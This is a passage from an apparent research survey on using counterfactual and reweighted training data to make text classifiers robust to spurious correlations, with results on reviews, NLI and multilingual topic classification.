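Researchers can sometimes do without edits altogether. If they know which attribute is spurious, they can give each original example the weight

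$$w_i = \frac{P(y_i)\,P(c_i)}{P(y_i, c_i)},$$

where $y_i$ is its label and $c_i$ is the value of the attribute. Examples that go against the correlation then count for more, and the attribute no longer predicts the label. Feder and colleagues compared this with counterfactuals on restaurant reviews, after selecting the data so that mentioning the food was correlated with the rating. When the test data did not share the correlation, accuracy was 64% with ordinary training, 68% with weighting and 75% with counterfactuals that GPT-4 wrote. Weighting gave about a third of the gain at no editing cost.

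Rewriting reviews without regard to the spurious attribute gave worse results than counterfactual rewriting. Accuracy fell to 62% when GPT-4 rewrote one randomly chosen review in the style of another, and was 70% when it did this only for pairs with matching ratings. The counterfactual set had about 2,500 rewrites and the other two had about 1,000 or fewer, so its larger size may explain part of its lead.

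### Resemblance between the edits and the test data

The same counterfactuals can help on one test and hurt on another. Feder and colleagues' rewrites raised accuracy by 11 points on restaurant reviews without the misleading correlation, but lowered it from 85% to 84% in an experiment without such a distribution shift. Deng and colleagues' least variable seeds, which did badly on SNLI, gave better results than the most variable ones on Adversarial NLI (47.2% against 45.1%). Researchers who each used only one of these tests could reach opposite conclusions about which data are better.

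*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* has the most detailed results on this point. The researchers used three language models to write counterfactuals for XNLI and SIB200, a dataset of sentences on seven topics, and then used the counterfactuals to train a multilingual version of BERT. In one set-up the original examples were all in English, and in the other they were in six languages. The table shows the range of changes in accuracy, in percentage points, across the three generators.

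| Test language | Inference, English originals | Inference, originals in six languages | Topics, originals in six languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +1.2 to +3.0 | +1.2 to +2.4 | +1.0 to +4.0 |
| Spanish | −2.5 to −0.6 | +1.2 to +2.6 | +1.0 to +2.0 |
| German | −1.8 to +0.2 | +0.7 to +1.1 | −3.0 to 0.0 |
| Arabic | −5.1 to −2.0 | +1.6 to +1.9 | −5.1 to +2.0 |
| Hindi | −4.8 to −0.8 | −0.9 to +0.4 | −5.1 to +3.0 |
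| Swahili | −1.9 to +0.3 | −3.8 to −1.3 | −8.1 to −2.0 |

When the originals were all in English, counterfactuals improved inference in English and usually harmed it in the other languages. When the originals were in all six languages, counterfactuals also helped in Spanish, German and Arabic. The losses in Swahili probably have more to do with the quality of the counterfactuals, since the generators changed the classifier's prediction least often on Swahili inference pairs.

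Training on such counterfactuals lowered accuracy on human-written English counterfactuals (see the previous section), but here it raised accuracy on ordinary English pairs. These pairs come from the same source as the original training data, so the gain is not evidence of out-of-distribution generalisation. It may reflect extra training on familiar sentences.

The topic results are less reliable. The scores change in steps of about one point, which suggests that the test set has roughly a hundred sentences. Most of the gains and losses would then come from a handful of sentences.

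A close match with the test data isn't always necessary, however. Balashankar and colleagues compared their best model, trained on film reviews and 1,000 generated edits, with models trained on data from each test source. Their best model had an average error of 9.6%, only slightly higher than the 9.0% of the other models. For sentiment, training on edits of film reviews also worked well on Amazon clothing reviews and Twitter posts.

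The effect of diversity is also hard to separate from that of a close match between the edits and the test set. A narrow set of edits can cover one test set well, as Tailor's did with HANS, and cover another poorly. Good results on one new dataset could therefore come from either a lucky match or broad coverage. Testing on several unrelated datasets would help, because broad coverage should give steadier results across them.
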